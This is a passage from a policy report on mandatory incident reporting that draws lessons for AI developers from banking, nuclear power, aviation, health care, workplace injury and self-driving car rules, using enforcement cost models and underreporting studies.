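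The comparison with banks is limited because a bank reports on its customers, at little risk to itself, while an AI developer reports on itself and may be handing evidence to people who want to sue it. A flood of reports is therefore most likely for events that developers risk little by reporting, such as attempted misuse that a safeguard blocked. Regulators could receive thousands of these while developers still have more to lose by reporting the most damaging incidents than by hiding them. Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report, but for AI developers a fee would add to a deterrent that may already be too strong.

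### Vague triggers

When a rule is vague about which events count, firms can interpret it in whichever way is cheaper for them. According to BankersOnline, American banks must file a report when they know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" wrongdoing. Takáts notes that the authorities deliberately left suspicion vague so that criminals could not learn exactly what to avoid. Filing was the safe choice for banks because reports were cheap and fines for omissions were large. If reports were expensive and fines small, an AI developer would have reason to decide that an event did not count.

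Suppose, for example, that lawmakers made the October 2026 federal guidance binding, including the condition that an agent's actions be "significant" to count as a control incident. A developer could write a memo arguing that an event was not significant, and if the event came to light, the regulator would have to show that the memo was wrong. If the regulator succeeded in 40 percent of cases, the developer's risk of a sanction would fall from 0.2 to 0.08, and the sanction needed to make reporting the cheaper choice would rise from $25 million to $62.5 million.

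Staff who decide whether a borderline event must be reported know that one answer will cost their employer millions of dollars, and even honest staff may lean towards the other without meaning to. Lawmakers can reduce this bias by listing specific triggers for reporting, such as a death or an agent's unauthorized access to another organization's computers. But a specific list will miss incidents that nobody anticipated, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes so quickly.

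### The case against mandates

Opponents of compulsory reporting for AI raise some of the same problems. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, warned that overly broad requirements could burden developers and produce low-value information, according to Legal.io's *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*. He also warned that plaintiffs could use the reports against the companies that file them.

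Kaplow and Shavell's model, which includes the administrative cost of handling reports and penalties, partly supports the objection about burden. If a regulator inspects one firm in five, self-reporting saves the regulator money only if an inspection costs more than four times as much as handling a report. This is probably true for a serious AI incident, since an inspector might have to read months of an agent's logs. It may not be true for trivial events, and Kaplow and Shavell conclude that reporting may not be worth requiring below some level of harm. This is an argument for a reporting threshold rather than for a purely voluntary scheme. They also note that early reports can help limit the damage, as with a toxic spill, a benefit that the comparison of administrative costs leaves out.

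The American bank figures support the worry about low-value information, though the Italian and Dutch results suggest that much depends on how regulators enforce the duty. The Future Society, a nonprofit that campaigns for a national incident database, proposes a way to meet both objections. Developers would have to report deaths, disruptions of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and could report operational failures and near misses voluntarily. This would keep the number of compulsory reports small, but the record of near misses would have the same gaps as any other voluntary record.

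Thierer's point about lawsuits accurately describes R, but it doesn't support voluntary reporting. A firm that fears lawsuits has even more reason to stay silent when silence is legal. Lawsuits also aren't purely a waste, since some of the money goes to people the incident harmed. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society argues that reporting can even reduce a company's legal exposure, because a company that takes part and learns from other firms' incidents can show a court that it took reasonable care. That may help a company with a good safety record, but it would do less for one whose report reveals that it ignored a known problem.

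Lawsuits do provide a strong argument against weak mandates. In the first example, a firm that obeys the law loses $5 million, while a competitor that breaks it loses $200,000 on average. The law would leave honest firms $4.8 million worse off per incident, and the others still wouldn't report. Under a voluntary scheme, the honest firm could at least legally stay silent. Lawmakers could fix this by raising the sanction or the chance of detection, or by protecting firms that report, but a mandate without any of these might be worse than having no mandate.

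Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, thinks that hidden breaches tend to surface eventually. If he is right, the probability of detection is higher than most firms assume, and modest sanctions might be enough to deter them from withholding reports. His claim is difficult to check because nobody can count the breaches that never surfaced.

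## How do aviation and nuclear power get every operator to report?

Airlines and nuclear plants need a government license to operate, so the authorities know which firms must report. The authorities also inspect operators, and a serious accident is very hard to hide. These pressures work alongside the legal duty to report, so it is difficult to tell how much the duty achieves by itself. Cases in which operators reported late, reported falsely or did not report offer some evidence.

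### What a US nuclear plant must report

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial nuclear plants in the United States. The company that holds the license must report to it, first by phone and then in writing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets the deadlines for the call, which depend on the event. These are the main ones:

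| What happens | Deadline for notifying the NRC |
|---|---|
| The plant declares an emergency | Immediately after it tells state or local agencies, and within 1 hour |
| Staff depart from the license's operating limits, as they may in an emergency | 1 hour |
| The operating limits force a shutdown, the protection system trips a running reactor, or the company plans a news release about a safety matter | 4 hours |
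| A main safety barrier has seriously deteriorated, or a fault could have stopped an essential safety system from working | 8 hours |

The calls go to an operations officer at the commission's headquarters. According to NRC guidance, they are urgent because the commission may have to act at once to protect the public and needs accurate information if the public becomes alarmed. During the event, the plant must also report any worsening and any plant behavior that staff don't understand.

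The plant must submit the written account, called a licensee event report, within 60 days of discovering the event. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* requires the report to be clear enough for a reactor engineer who does not know that plant. The company must give the cause of each failure or human error, if it knows it, and explain how staff found the problem and what the consequences could have been. It must also mention similar earlier events at the plant and say how it will prevent another. The company has to report an event even if staff discover it three years late.

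Many of the triggers cover near misses. Suppose a plant has two emergency cooling pumps, either of which could cool the reactor alone. If one breaks and staff repair it within the time the license allows, the plant generally doesn't have to report it. If the same faulty part has disabled both, the plant must call the NRC within eight hours and send a written report within 60 days, even if the reactor never needed the pumps. The NRC sets these criteria, though phrases such as "seriously degraded" still call for judgment. The October 2026 guidance on AI agents instead lets each developer set its own criteria.

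A regulator can also require too many reports. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) revised both rules, partly so that plants would not have to report events with little or no safety significance. American banks filed very many low-value reports when they faced heavy fines for leaving anything out.

### What happens to a plant that stays silent

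The NRC stations at least two inspectors at every operating plant. They can walk around the site, read its logs and compare them with what the company has reported. Some events are also visible from outside, because a reactor that shuts down stops supplying the grid. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an industry executive who puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. The company loses that money whether or not it files a report, so a manager saves little by withholding one.

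The NRC can fine a company that breaks the reporting rules and can suspend or revoke its license. Deliberately lying to the commission is a crime.

### Why every operator joined INPO

In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a relief valve stuck open and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that no clear warning about the Ohio incident had reached the Three Mile Island operators.

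That year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which circulates such lessons and checks how well each plant is run. No law requires a utility to join, but according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every organization with the authority to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had been a member since the start. INPO has since reported 22 members, down from 27 in 2007. It still counts every license holder as a member, so fewer companies now hold licenses.

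INPO sends teams to judge each plant against standards that the industry helps write and that often go beyond the law. Engineers from other utilities join these teams, and in 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments. The team gives the plant a numerical grade and lists its shortcomings, and INPO later checks whether the plant has fixed them. NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho that the process is far more intrusive than anything his agency does. INPO also writes up events at one plant to warn the others, as its executive Jeff Place explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

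The evaluations are confidential. INPO doesn't pass them to the NRC, though it encourages plants to let NRC staff read them on site, and members avoid using them in lawsuits. Confidentiality makes it easier to be candid, but it could also help a plant hide a serious fault, so INPO makes an exception. If it learns of something that federal rules require a plant to report, it tells the plant's managers, and if they haven't reported it, INPO must make sure that the NRC is told. Managers who want to withhold a report therefore have to hide the event from engineers who run similar plants as well as from government inspectors.

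Utilities accept this partly because they believe that an accident at one plant hurts them all. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," one nuclear official said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book on how the industry changed after Three Mile Island, treats INPO as a surprising success of self-regulation, and its title describes the utilities' position. The 2011 Fukushima accident later supported their belief. Camacho recalls that it halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and spurred Germany to phase it out.

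Utilities also have a financial stake in each other's safety, because the Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. In *Why is INPO far more effective*, a blog post that is otherwise scathing about the NRC, Devanney argues that the act made the utilities each other's insurers and that Three Mile Island made them realize this.

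Insurance also gives INPO much of its power over individual companies. Members that belong to the industry's mutual insurer let the insurer read INPO's evaluations for anything that might affect whether it can cover them. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, a plant's rating affects what it pays for insurance. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get coverage. INPO says only that suspending a member would limit the utility's ability to get insurance.

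INPO has never had to suspend anyone. It first works with the plant's managers, then approaches the chief executive and, if necessary, the board. The CSIS slides list changes of leadership and even shutdowns among the possible results. Chief executives also have to defend their plants' performance to their peers, and James Ellis, a former head of INPO, puts their involvement first among five reasons the institute works. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

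The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends knowledgeable inspectors into nuclear plants, so a badly run plant cannot use its membership to hide its problems the way heavy polluters could in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program.

In the early 1980s a typical nuclear plant had six automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2007 most had none. This fall is probably real because shutdowns are hard to hide, whereas a fall in reported incidents can mean that firms are hiding more of them. It is less clear how much of the improvement INPO caused, since the NRC was also putting more pressure on plants and utilities earn more when their reactors keep running. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modeled INPO's effect and attributed a reduction in unexpected shutdowns to it.

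New companies may be harder to bring in. By April 2026 only one of the nine firms in the Department of Energy's pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. Several others told Camacho that they might join, and many startups have only designs so far, so their absence doesn't show that they have anything to hide. A former NRC official suggested to him that newcomers, who haven't seen the benefits, tend to regard INPO as red tape. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, a plant licensed under Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules, must file the same written report within 60 days whether or not its owner belongs to INPO.

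### How US airlines notify accident investigators

An American airline needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it reports accidents to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them and does not regulate airlines. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires the operator to notify the nearest NTSB office immediately of any accident, meaning an event between boarding and leaving the aircraft in which somebody dies or is seriously hurt, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. It must also report certain serious incidents, including a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls and, for airlines, a landing on the wrong runway. The operator then has 10 days to send a written report on an accident, but has to write one on an incident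 only if the board asks.

These definitions are precise. If a flight attendant breaks an ankle in turbulence, the airline has had an accident, but a simple fracture of a finger doesn't count. Damage to a wingtip doesn't count either, but if the wingtip hit a hangar and the hangar needs repairs worth more than $25,000, the airline must still notify the board. This precision gives operators little room to argue about such cases, but it also means that some alarming events fall just outside the list.

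The NTSB has expanded the list as gaps became apparent. In 2010 it added six types of incident, including engine failures that throw out debris other than through the exhaust. Airlines already had to tell the FAA about engine failures, but according to Holland & Knight's *NTSB Amends Reporting Requirements* (2010), the board said it had lost critical evidence because it heard about them late. Operators must also preserve the wreckage and all relevant records of a notifiable event until investigators take over, since repairing an engine may destroy evidence of why it failed.

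The direct penalty for not notifying the NTSB is at most $1,000 for each day that a violation continues, a statutory limit that the board adjusts for inflation. A fine that small cannot explain why airlines report crashes. The board would hear of a crash within minutes from air traffic controllers, passengers or the news, so the duty to notify mostly adds speed and helps preserve evidence. The duty matters more for an engine failure that few people outside the airline know about, and the board found that notices of such failures were arriving too late.

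### How Europe protects people who report

European law covers many more events. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) applies to any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or the people around it, or could if left uncorrected. The duty to report falls first on individuals, including the pilot in command, the mechanic who signs off the aircraft, air traffic staff and the people who load and fuel it. They have 72 hours to report a significant risk to their employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the national authority or, for some firms, the EU's aviation safety agency. If the employer identifies a safety risk, it must send any preliminary analysis within 30 days and normally the final analysis within three months. The authority monitors the firm's response and can require further action. All the reports go into a shared European database.

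The duty to report falls on individuals, so a manager cannot easily suppress an event. When two aircraft pass too close to each other, two pilots and often a controller must each report it. If each of the three had only a 60 percent chance of reporting and decided independently, the chance that nobody would report would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 percent. Colleagues don't always decide independently, so the real chance could be higher.

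The people who know most about a mistake are often the ones who made it, so the regulation protects them under a principle called "just culture". Employers must not punish staff because of what a report reveals, and nobody may use the report against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. Governments must not take action over unintentional breaches that they learn about only through a report, unless national criminal law provides otherwise. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. It also should not cover someone who deliberately failed to report an event they had a duty to report and is then named in a colleague's report, so staying silent can be riskier than reporting. In the United States, aviation staff can report in confidence to a voluntary system that NASA runs.

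Airlines also get some protection, because European authorities may not use the reports to assign blame or liability, though victims can still sue. The public sees only anonymous, aggregated information, so passengers cannot look up which airline has the most near misses. The rules reduce public accountability in order to get more reports.

According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020), the EU's aviation incident database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015, when the reporting regulation took effect, and 291,458 in 2019, an increase of about 45 percent. Over the same period the accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights, so the increase probably reflects more reporting rather than greater danger. The Commission thinks the regulation likely contributed to the fall in accidents but could not separate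 its effect from those of other safety measures.

Reporting was already compulsory before 2015, so a new requirement to report cannot explain the increase. A 2003 directive had required governments to set up mandatory systems, but it did not cover firms. The increase followed a law that required firms to run their own reporting systems, set deadlines for analysis and strengthened protection for staff.

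The Commission could not tell how far firms and individuals had met their legal duty to report, because most governments store mandatory and voluntary reports together. It found that some firms were slow to set up reporting systems, which had led to fewer reports. Protection for people who report was also incomplete. Eleven member states had failed to appoint a body to enforce the just-culture rules, and the Commission opened legal proceedings against them. In small firms, colleagues could sometimes work out who had filed a report even without a name on it.

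### False and missing reports

Davis-Besse, the plant whose stuck valve had foreshadowed Three Mile Island, later became the best-known case of false reporting in American nuclear power. In 2001, after other plants found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's lid, the NRC asked operators how well they had inspected theirs. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, gave reassuring answers, and the commission let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the reactor's pressure.

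The plant stayed shut for about two years. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million. The following year the company admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the commission, and it paid $28 million under an agreement that avoided a criminal trial. Neither the inspectors stationed at the plant nor INPO's visiting teams had caught the damage. INPO, which describes the case as a defining moment for the industry, afterwards sent recommendations to every American plant.

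In 1987 an informant told the NRC that control room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. Within days the NRC ordered the plant to close, and it stayed closed for about two years. The NRC also proposed a $1.25 million fine.

Both cases involved something outsiders couldn't see, which fits the idea that firms are most likely to withhold events that leave no trace outside the firm. But two cases show little about how often operators conceal events, and concealment that was never discovered wouldn't appear in such a list.

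### What the legal duty adds

The reporting condition from the previous section helps separate the legal duty to report from the pressures around it. Suppose that reporting any event would cost a plant's owner $5 million. The table shows the average cost of withholding the report in two cases, one where the only sanction is a $1 million fine and one where the regulator would close the plant at a cost of $200 million.

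| Event | Chance that it comes to light | Average cost of silence: fine only | Average cost of silence: closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident that the public sees | 1 | $1 million | $200 million |
| A fault that inspectors may find | 0.3 | $0.3 million | $60 million |
| A fault hidden inside the reactor | 0.02 | $0.02 million | $4 million |

As in the earlier example, the fine alone never makes reporting the cheaper choice. The threat of closure does so for the first two events, but the hidden fault is still cheaper to conceal. Davis-Besse's managers were in roughly that situation, though they may not have known how bad the damage was.

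The duty is still useful. Without it, inspectors who found an unreported fault could demand a repair but would have no grounds to punish the failure to report it. The duty also defines which events companies must report and how quickly, so a company cannot claim afterwards that it thought an event was too small to mention. People who would obey the law anyway also need to know what it requires.

The NRC now plans to inspect plants less often. Camacho reports that Nieh has defended this by saying that the industry has an extremely strong safety culture. If he is right, little may change. But in the example, if fewer inspections cut the chance of finding the second kind of fault from 0.3 to 0.02, staying silent would cost an operator $4 million on average, less than reporting would, even though the duty to report, the license and the threat of closure had not changed.

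## How much goes unreported in health care and workplaces despite legal duties?

The law requires hospitals, nursing homes, drug makers and employers to take part in incident reporting systems. But their regulators lack many of the advantages that aviation and nuclear regulators have. The United States has thousands of hospitals and does not station federal inspectors in them as it does in nuclear plants. Harm to a patient can also look like the illness that brought the patient in. When researchers checked several of these systems against other sources, they usually found that a large share of events was missing, sometimes more than nine in ten.

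### Hospitals

Hospitals that take part in Medicare, the US government's health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, must track harm to their patients and analyze the causes. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), tested how well hospitals did this. It used record review, in which experts read patients' files to identify cases of harm, then check whether the organization's own system contains a report of each one.

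HHS OIG took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Coders and nurses screened the files, and physicians reviewed the 420 cases they flagged, finding 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG then asked the 195 hospitals involved for any reports of these events, and 189 hospitals, accounting for 293 events, replied. All of them had incident reporting systems, but the systems contained 40 of the 293 events, so 86 percent were missing. Staff had reported 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability.

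The 86 percent is not the share of events that hospitals illegally concealed, because the reporting systems were internal and Medicare's rules did not say which events hospitals had to track or how. Some of the harm, such as a known side effect of a drug, involved no mistake. The hospitals also answered two years after the events, and HHS OIG warns that they may have lost some reports or held them back for fear of liability, in which case the true share of unreported events would be lower. But record review can find only harm that left a trace in the patient's file.

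HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* (2012) checked whether hospitals reported harm to an outside authority when they were required to. In 2008 about half the states collected reports of harm from hospitals, and most required reports only of certain serious events. Of the 293 events it examined, 35 met a state's criteria for compulsory reporting, and hospitals had reported 3 of those. Six of the 32 unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. This is direct evidence of underreporting, but the sample is small, and 22 of the 35 events happened in Pennsylvania, which required reports of harm of any severity.

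The hospitals had internal records of only 4 of the 35 events, and they reported 3 of those 4 to the state. HHS OIG concluded that hospitals were mostly failing to identify events, not neglecting to report those they knew about. That is probably right, though a missing record doesn't prove that nobody knew. Some of the patients needed treatment to keep them alive, so staff must have realized something had gone wrong, even if they didn't consider it a reportable event.

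A later round of the research, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), looked at patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals answered questions about 266 events. Their systems had missed 49 percent, and the inspectors could not tell whether another 16 percent had been captured. Hospitals had certainly captured the remaining 94 events, or 35 percent.

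This large improvement over 14 percent may come more from hospitals searching harder than from staff filing more reports. The new study also counted events that hospitals caught through other kinds of surveillance, and hospitals most often found the 94 events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined the 94 harm events that hospitals knew about. State or federal rules required hospitals to report 15 of them to an outside body, and they reported 5. CMS, which runs Medicare, can cut payments to hospitals that don't report certain infections. Hospitals reported 4 of the 9 infections that federal rules covered but only 1 of the 8 events that state rules covered. Two events fell under both sets of rules. Two of the events that hospitals didn't report to states had contributed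 to deaths.

Hospitals also volunteered reports on 7 of the 79 events that no rule covered, or about 9 percent, compared with a third of the events they had to report. The duty may have increased reporting, but the two groups contained different kinds of event, and the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. The inspectors counted "don't know" as a failure to report, so the true rate for required reports could be somewhat higher.

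One of the missing reports concerned an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals. Staff thought the patient already had the infection on arrival, in which case the hospital didn't have to report it. Physicians working for HHS OIG found that it had developed more than three days after admission. The error worked in the hospital's favor, but it could easily have been an honest mistake.

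Nobody was checking very closely how hospitals collected information about harm. Most hospitals satisfy Medicare through private accreditation bodies, which told the HHS inspector general for the 2012 report that they looked at how hospitals used this information but wouldn't examine how they collected it unless they came across a problem. A hospital with suspiciously few reports was therefore unlikely to face many questions. In 2025 the inspector general recommended that Medicare's inspectors give the duty to track harm a higher priority, but closed the recommendation that November even though the Medicare agency hadn't acted on it.

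### Nursing homes

Nursing homes have a more precise duty. When a resident goes into hospital, the home must send Medicare's administrators an assessment that includes whether the resident had a fall that caused a major injury, such as a broken bone. Medicare publishes each home's rate of these falls on a website for families choosing a home. The rate for residents who stay more than 100 days also counts towards the home's star rating.

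HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) compared nursing homes' assessments with the bills that hospitals sent to Medicare. Hospitals have no stake in nursing homes' ratings, so their bills are a good independent source. The bills showed 42,236 serious falls among residents between July 2022 and June 2023, and the homes had left out 18,369 of them (43 percent). The comparison includes only falls that led to a hospital stay, and hospitals may have miscoded some injuries. Still, it covers far more events than the hospital studies do, and the homes had a duty to report all of them.

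Nursing homes with the lowest published fall rates reported the smallest share of their falls. According to HHS OIG, homes with published rates of 2 percent or less failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls that appeared in hospital bills, while homes with rates of 5 percent or more failed to report about a third. One large home in New York reported 3 of its 13 serious falls. It had a five-star rating and a published fall rate of 1.3 percent, compared with a national average of 3.4 percent.

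This does not show that the most dangerous homes hid the most, because when two homes are equally dangerous, the one that leaves out more falls has a lower published rate. Either way, the published rates are a poor guide for families.

The inspectors did not determine why homes left out falls. Protecting a rating is an obvious motive, and for-profit homes left out 45 percent of falls, compared with 39 percent at nonprofit homes and 33 percent at government-owned ones. But only falls by long-stay residents affect the star ratings, and homes left out 27 percent of those, compared with 54 percent of falls by short-stay residents. If ratings were the main reason, homes should have left out long-stay falls more often. Staff may know less about residents who have just arrived.

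The rate also varied by state, from 21 percent in South Dakota to 64 percent in Washington, DC, although the same federal rule applied to all the homes. HHS OIG suggests that some states may train or inspect homes better than others. If so, the number of reports officials get depends heavily on how they apply a duty.

### Drugs and medical devices

The law also requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report harm. In the United States, a drug maker must tell the regulator about a serious reaction that the drug's label doesn't mention within 15 days of learning of it. Device makers usually have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their product may have caused, and hospitals must report deaths linked to devices too. Doctors, who are often the first to suspect that a drug has harmed someone, generally report only if they choose to.

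Doctors report few adverse drug reactions. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In these studies, researchers searched intensively for drug reactions in hospitals or general practices, then checked how many had reached a reporting system. Across 43 estimates, the median share that went unreported was 94 percent, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82 and 98 percent. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85 percent.

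The 94 percent is the result of a typical study, not a measurement of all drug reactions. The studies used different methods, and an intensive search also finds mild reactions that a regulator may not need to hear about. But later evidence suggests that severe reactions often go unreported too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4 percent of the 674 cases reached the national monitoring program. One Australian hospital center had reports for about 72 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, so higher rates are possible.

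These gaps limit what the makers' duties can achieve. Suppose a drug harms 1,000 patients and their doctors report 60 cases to the company. If the company passes on all 60, it has obeyed the law, but the regulator still doesn't know about the other 940. A higher fine for the company wouldn't help, because it can't report cases it hasn't been told about. The regulator would have to get doctors to report more cases, or require the company to look for cases itself.

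Companies sometimes misreport what they know. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators. It also discusses the diet drug dexfenfluramine, which had a known link to dangerously high blood pressure in the lungs. A company that disguises a reaction has still filed a report, so a regulator that only counts reports would not notice anything wrong.

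### Injuries at work

Record review requires a detailed file on each person. For workplace injuries, researchers often have only two incomplete lists, such as a government register and an insurer's claims. They can still estimate how many injuries are missing from both lists by using capture-recapture, a technique biologists use to count animals.

Suppose list A has 40 incidents, list B has 30, and 12 are on both. List A therefore contains 12 of the 30 incidents on list B, or 40 percent. If it contains 40 percent of all incidents as well, its 40 incidents are 40 percent of the total, which must be 100. The formula is

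total = (number on A × number on B) ÷ number on both = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 are missing from both.

This assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is as likely as any other incident to be on the other. Usually some incidents are more visible than others, so the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. For instance, suppose that of 100 incidents, 50 are visible and 50 leave no trace. List A includes 40 of the visible ones and list B includes 30, with 24 on both. The formula gives 40 × 30 ÷ 24, or 50, which leaves out all the hidden incidents.

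The estimate can also be too high if people who report an incident to one body think they needn't tell the other, because the lists then overlap too little. If only 6 incidents were on both lists in the first example, the formula would give 200. Failing to recognize that two entries describe the same incident also raises the estimate.

*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* applied this method to Sweden's official register of work injuries, to which employers must report, and an insurer's records. The register listed 70,063 injuries and the insurer's records listed 44,075, with 31,189 in both. The insurer therefore knew about 12,886 injuries that were not in the register, although some of them may not have met the register's criteria.

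Applying the formula directly gives a total of about 99,000 injuries, with about 16,000 on neither list. The researchers adjusted for workers' sex, age and country of birth to make the assumption that the lists were independent more plausible, and estimated that 13,522 injuries were on neither. By that estimate, the official register missed roughly 27 percent of all injuries. The true share may be higher, because serious injuries are probably more likely to reach both lists.

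The researchers estimated that 22.6 percent of injuries went unreported among workers in precarious jobs, compared with 15 percent among those in standard ones, and the share rose as jobs became less secure. Workers in precarious jobs may fear losing them if they report an injury, but they may also know less about the rules.

*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study of deaths at work, compared the two-list method's estimates with the number of deaths found by combining four registers. The results agreed within the margin of error. This is reassuring, but the method is likely to do worse with less visible injuries, such as a strained back. The study also found that the registers used different definitions, particularly of "accident", and that both the official and the insurance records missed deaths.

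Workers as well as employers fail to report injuries. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies of workers who did not report their own injuries or illnesses. They point out that the process starts with the worker's report to a manager or to the insurance scheme for injured workers. An employer who discourages workers from reporting may therefore end up with a clean record without falsifying it.

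### Why reports go missing

The missing reports have four main causes, and a legal duty affects each of them differently.

| Cause | Example | What a duty to report can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the event | A patient's symptoms appear after leaving hospital | Nothing, unless the law also requires the organization to look |
| Nobody recognized it as reportable | Staff regard bleeding as an expected side effect | Help, if it lists specific events and staff know the list |
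| Reporting was too much work | A nurse has no time, or thinks a colleague will do it | Give reporting more priority, but also add to the paperwork |
| Someone feared the consequences | A nursing home wants to protect its star rating | Make silence riskier, if someone checks |

In the hospital studies, the most common cause of missing reports was that staff didn't recognize the event as reportable. In the 2012 study, hospital administrators told inspectors that staff probably had not seen the event as reportable in 62 percent of all 293 cases. In another 25 percent, staff usually reported that kind of event but had not done so this time. If staff had reported every event they understood to be reportable, the systems would have captured 38 percent of events, up from 14 percent.

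The reasons in the later study were similar. Staff had not considered 46 percent of the events that hospitals missed to be harm. According to TechTarget, in about a fifth of cases they could not tell the event apart from the patient's underlying disease. Doctors who don't report drug reactions seem to have similar difficulties. In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) note that a 2009 review found a strong link between underreporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

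These explanations probably understate fear. The administrators were explaining their own hospitals' failures to a government inspector, and "staff did not realize" is a much safer answer than "staff were afraid" or "we preferred not to know". None of the hospital figures came from asking staff in confidence. Heavy workloads are hard to separate from the other causes, because a busy nurse is more likely to decide that a borderline event doesn't count. Administrators suspected that some reports were missing because staff lacked time or believed someone else would file them. Staff may also have doubted that reporting was worth the effort, since only 5 of the 40 reports in the first study led to a change in policy.

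Clear definitions help, but they aren't enough. Hospital administrators told the inspectors that staff commonly reported patient falls, as they were trained to do, and those reports stayed inside the hospital. Nursing homes also had a clear definition of a serious fall, but their reports counted toward a public rating, and they left out 43 percent of these falls. The two settings differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the consequences of reporting affect whether people report, even when they know what to report. A legal duty can outweigh those consequences only when the expected penalty for not reporting is greater than the expected loss from reporting. Medicare could have found the missing falls in hospital bills it already had, but it still based its published rates on what the homes reported.

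Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, who draw on health care to propose rules for AI, warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that a reporting duty that ignores the incentives of those who must report may produce "limited or superficial compliance". Like The Future Society, they would make reports compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events, at least at first, and leave the rest voluntary. But in both of the inspector general's studies, hospitals' reporting systems were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm, and hospitals reported only 1 of the 8 known events that state rules required them to report. A duty limited to severe events would therefore need the same outside checks as a broader one.

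## What have reporting rules for self-driving cars and cyberattacks shown?

Hospitals often fail to notice harm, but a carmaker or a software company may have a detailed electronic record of what went wrong. Outsiders usually can't see that record unless the company shares it. AI developers are in much the same position, so crash reports from automated cars and reports of cyberattacks are the closest precedents for AI incident reports.

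### Which crashes a carmaker must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, can order any company to send it reports. In June 2021 it used that power to issue a Standing General Order requiring reports of crashes involving cars that drive themselves or help people drive. Before that, carmakers had to report a death or injury only if somebody had alleged a defect, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. They reported quarterly, and the reports didn't show whether the car had any automation.

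The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human must keep watching the road. The order applies only to the companies that NHTSA names (106 in May 2026), and they must comply.

The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

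| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to the hospital, an air bag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle had to be towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, of more than $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
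| Less damage, but the car crashed alone or hit something | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, after another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
| A near miss without any impact | No report | No report |

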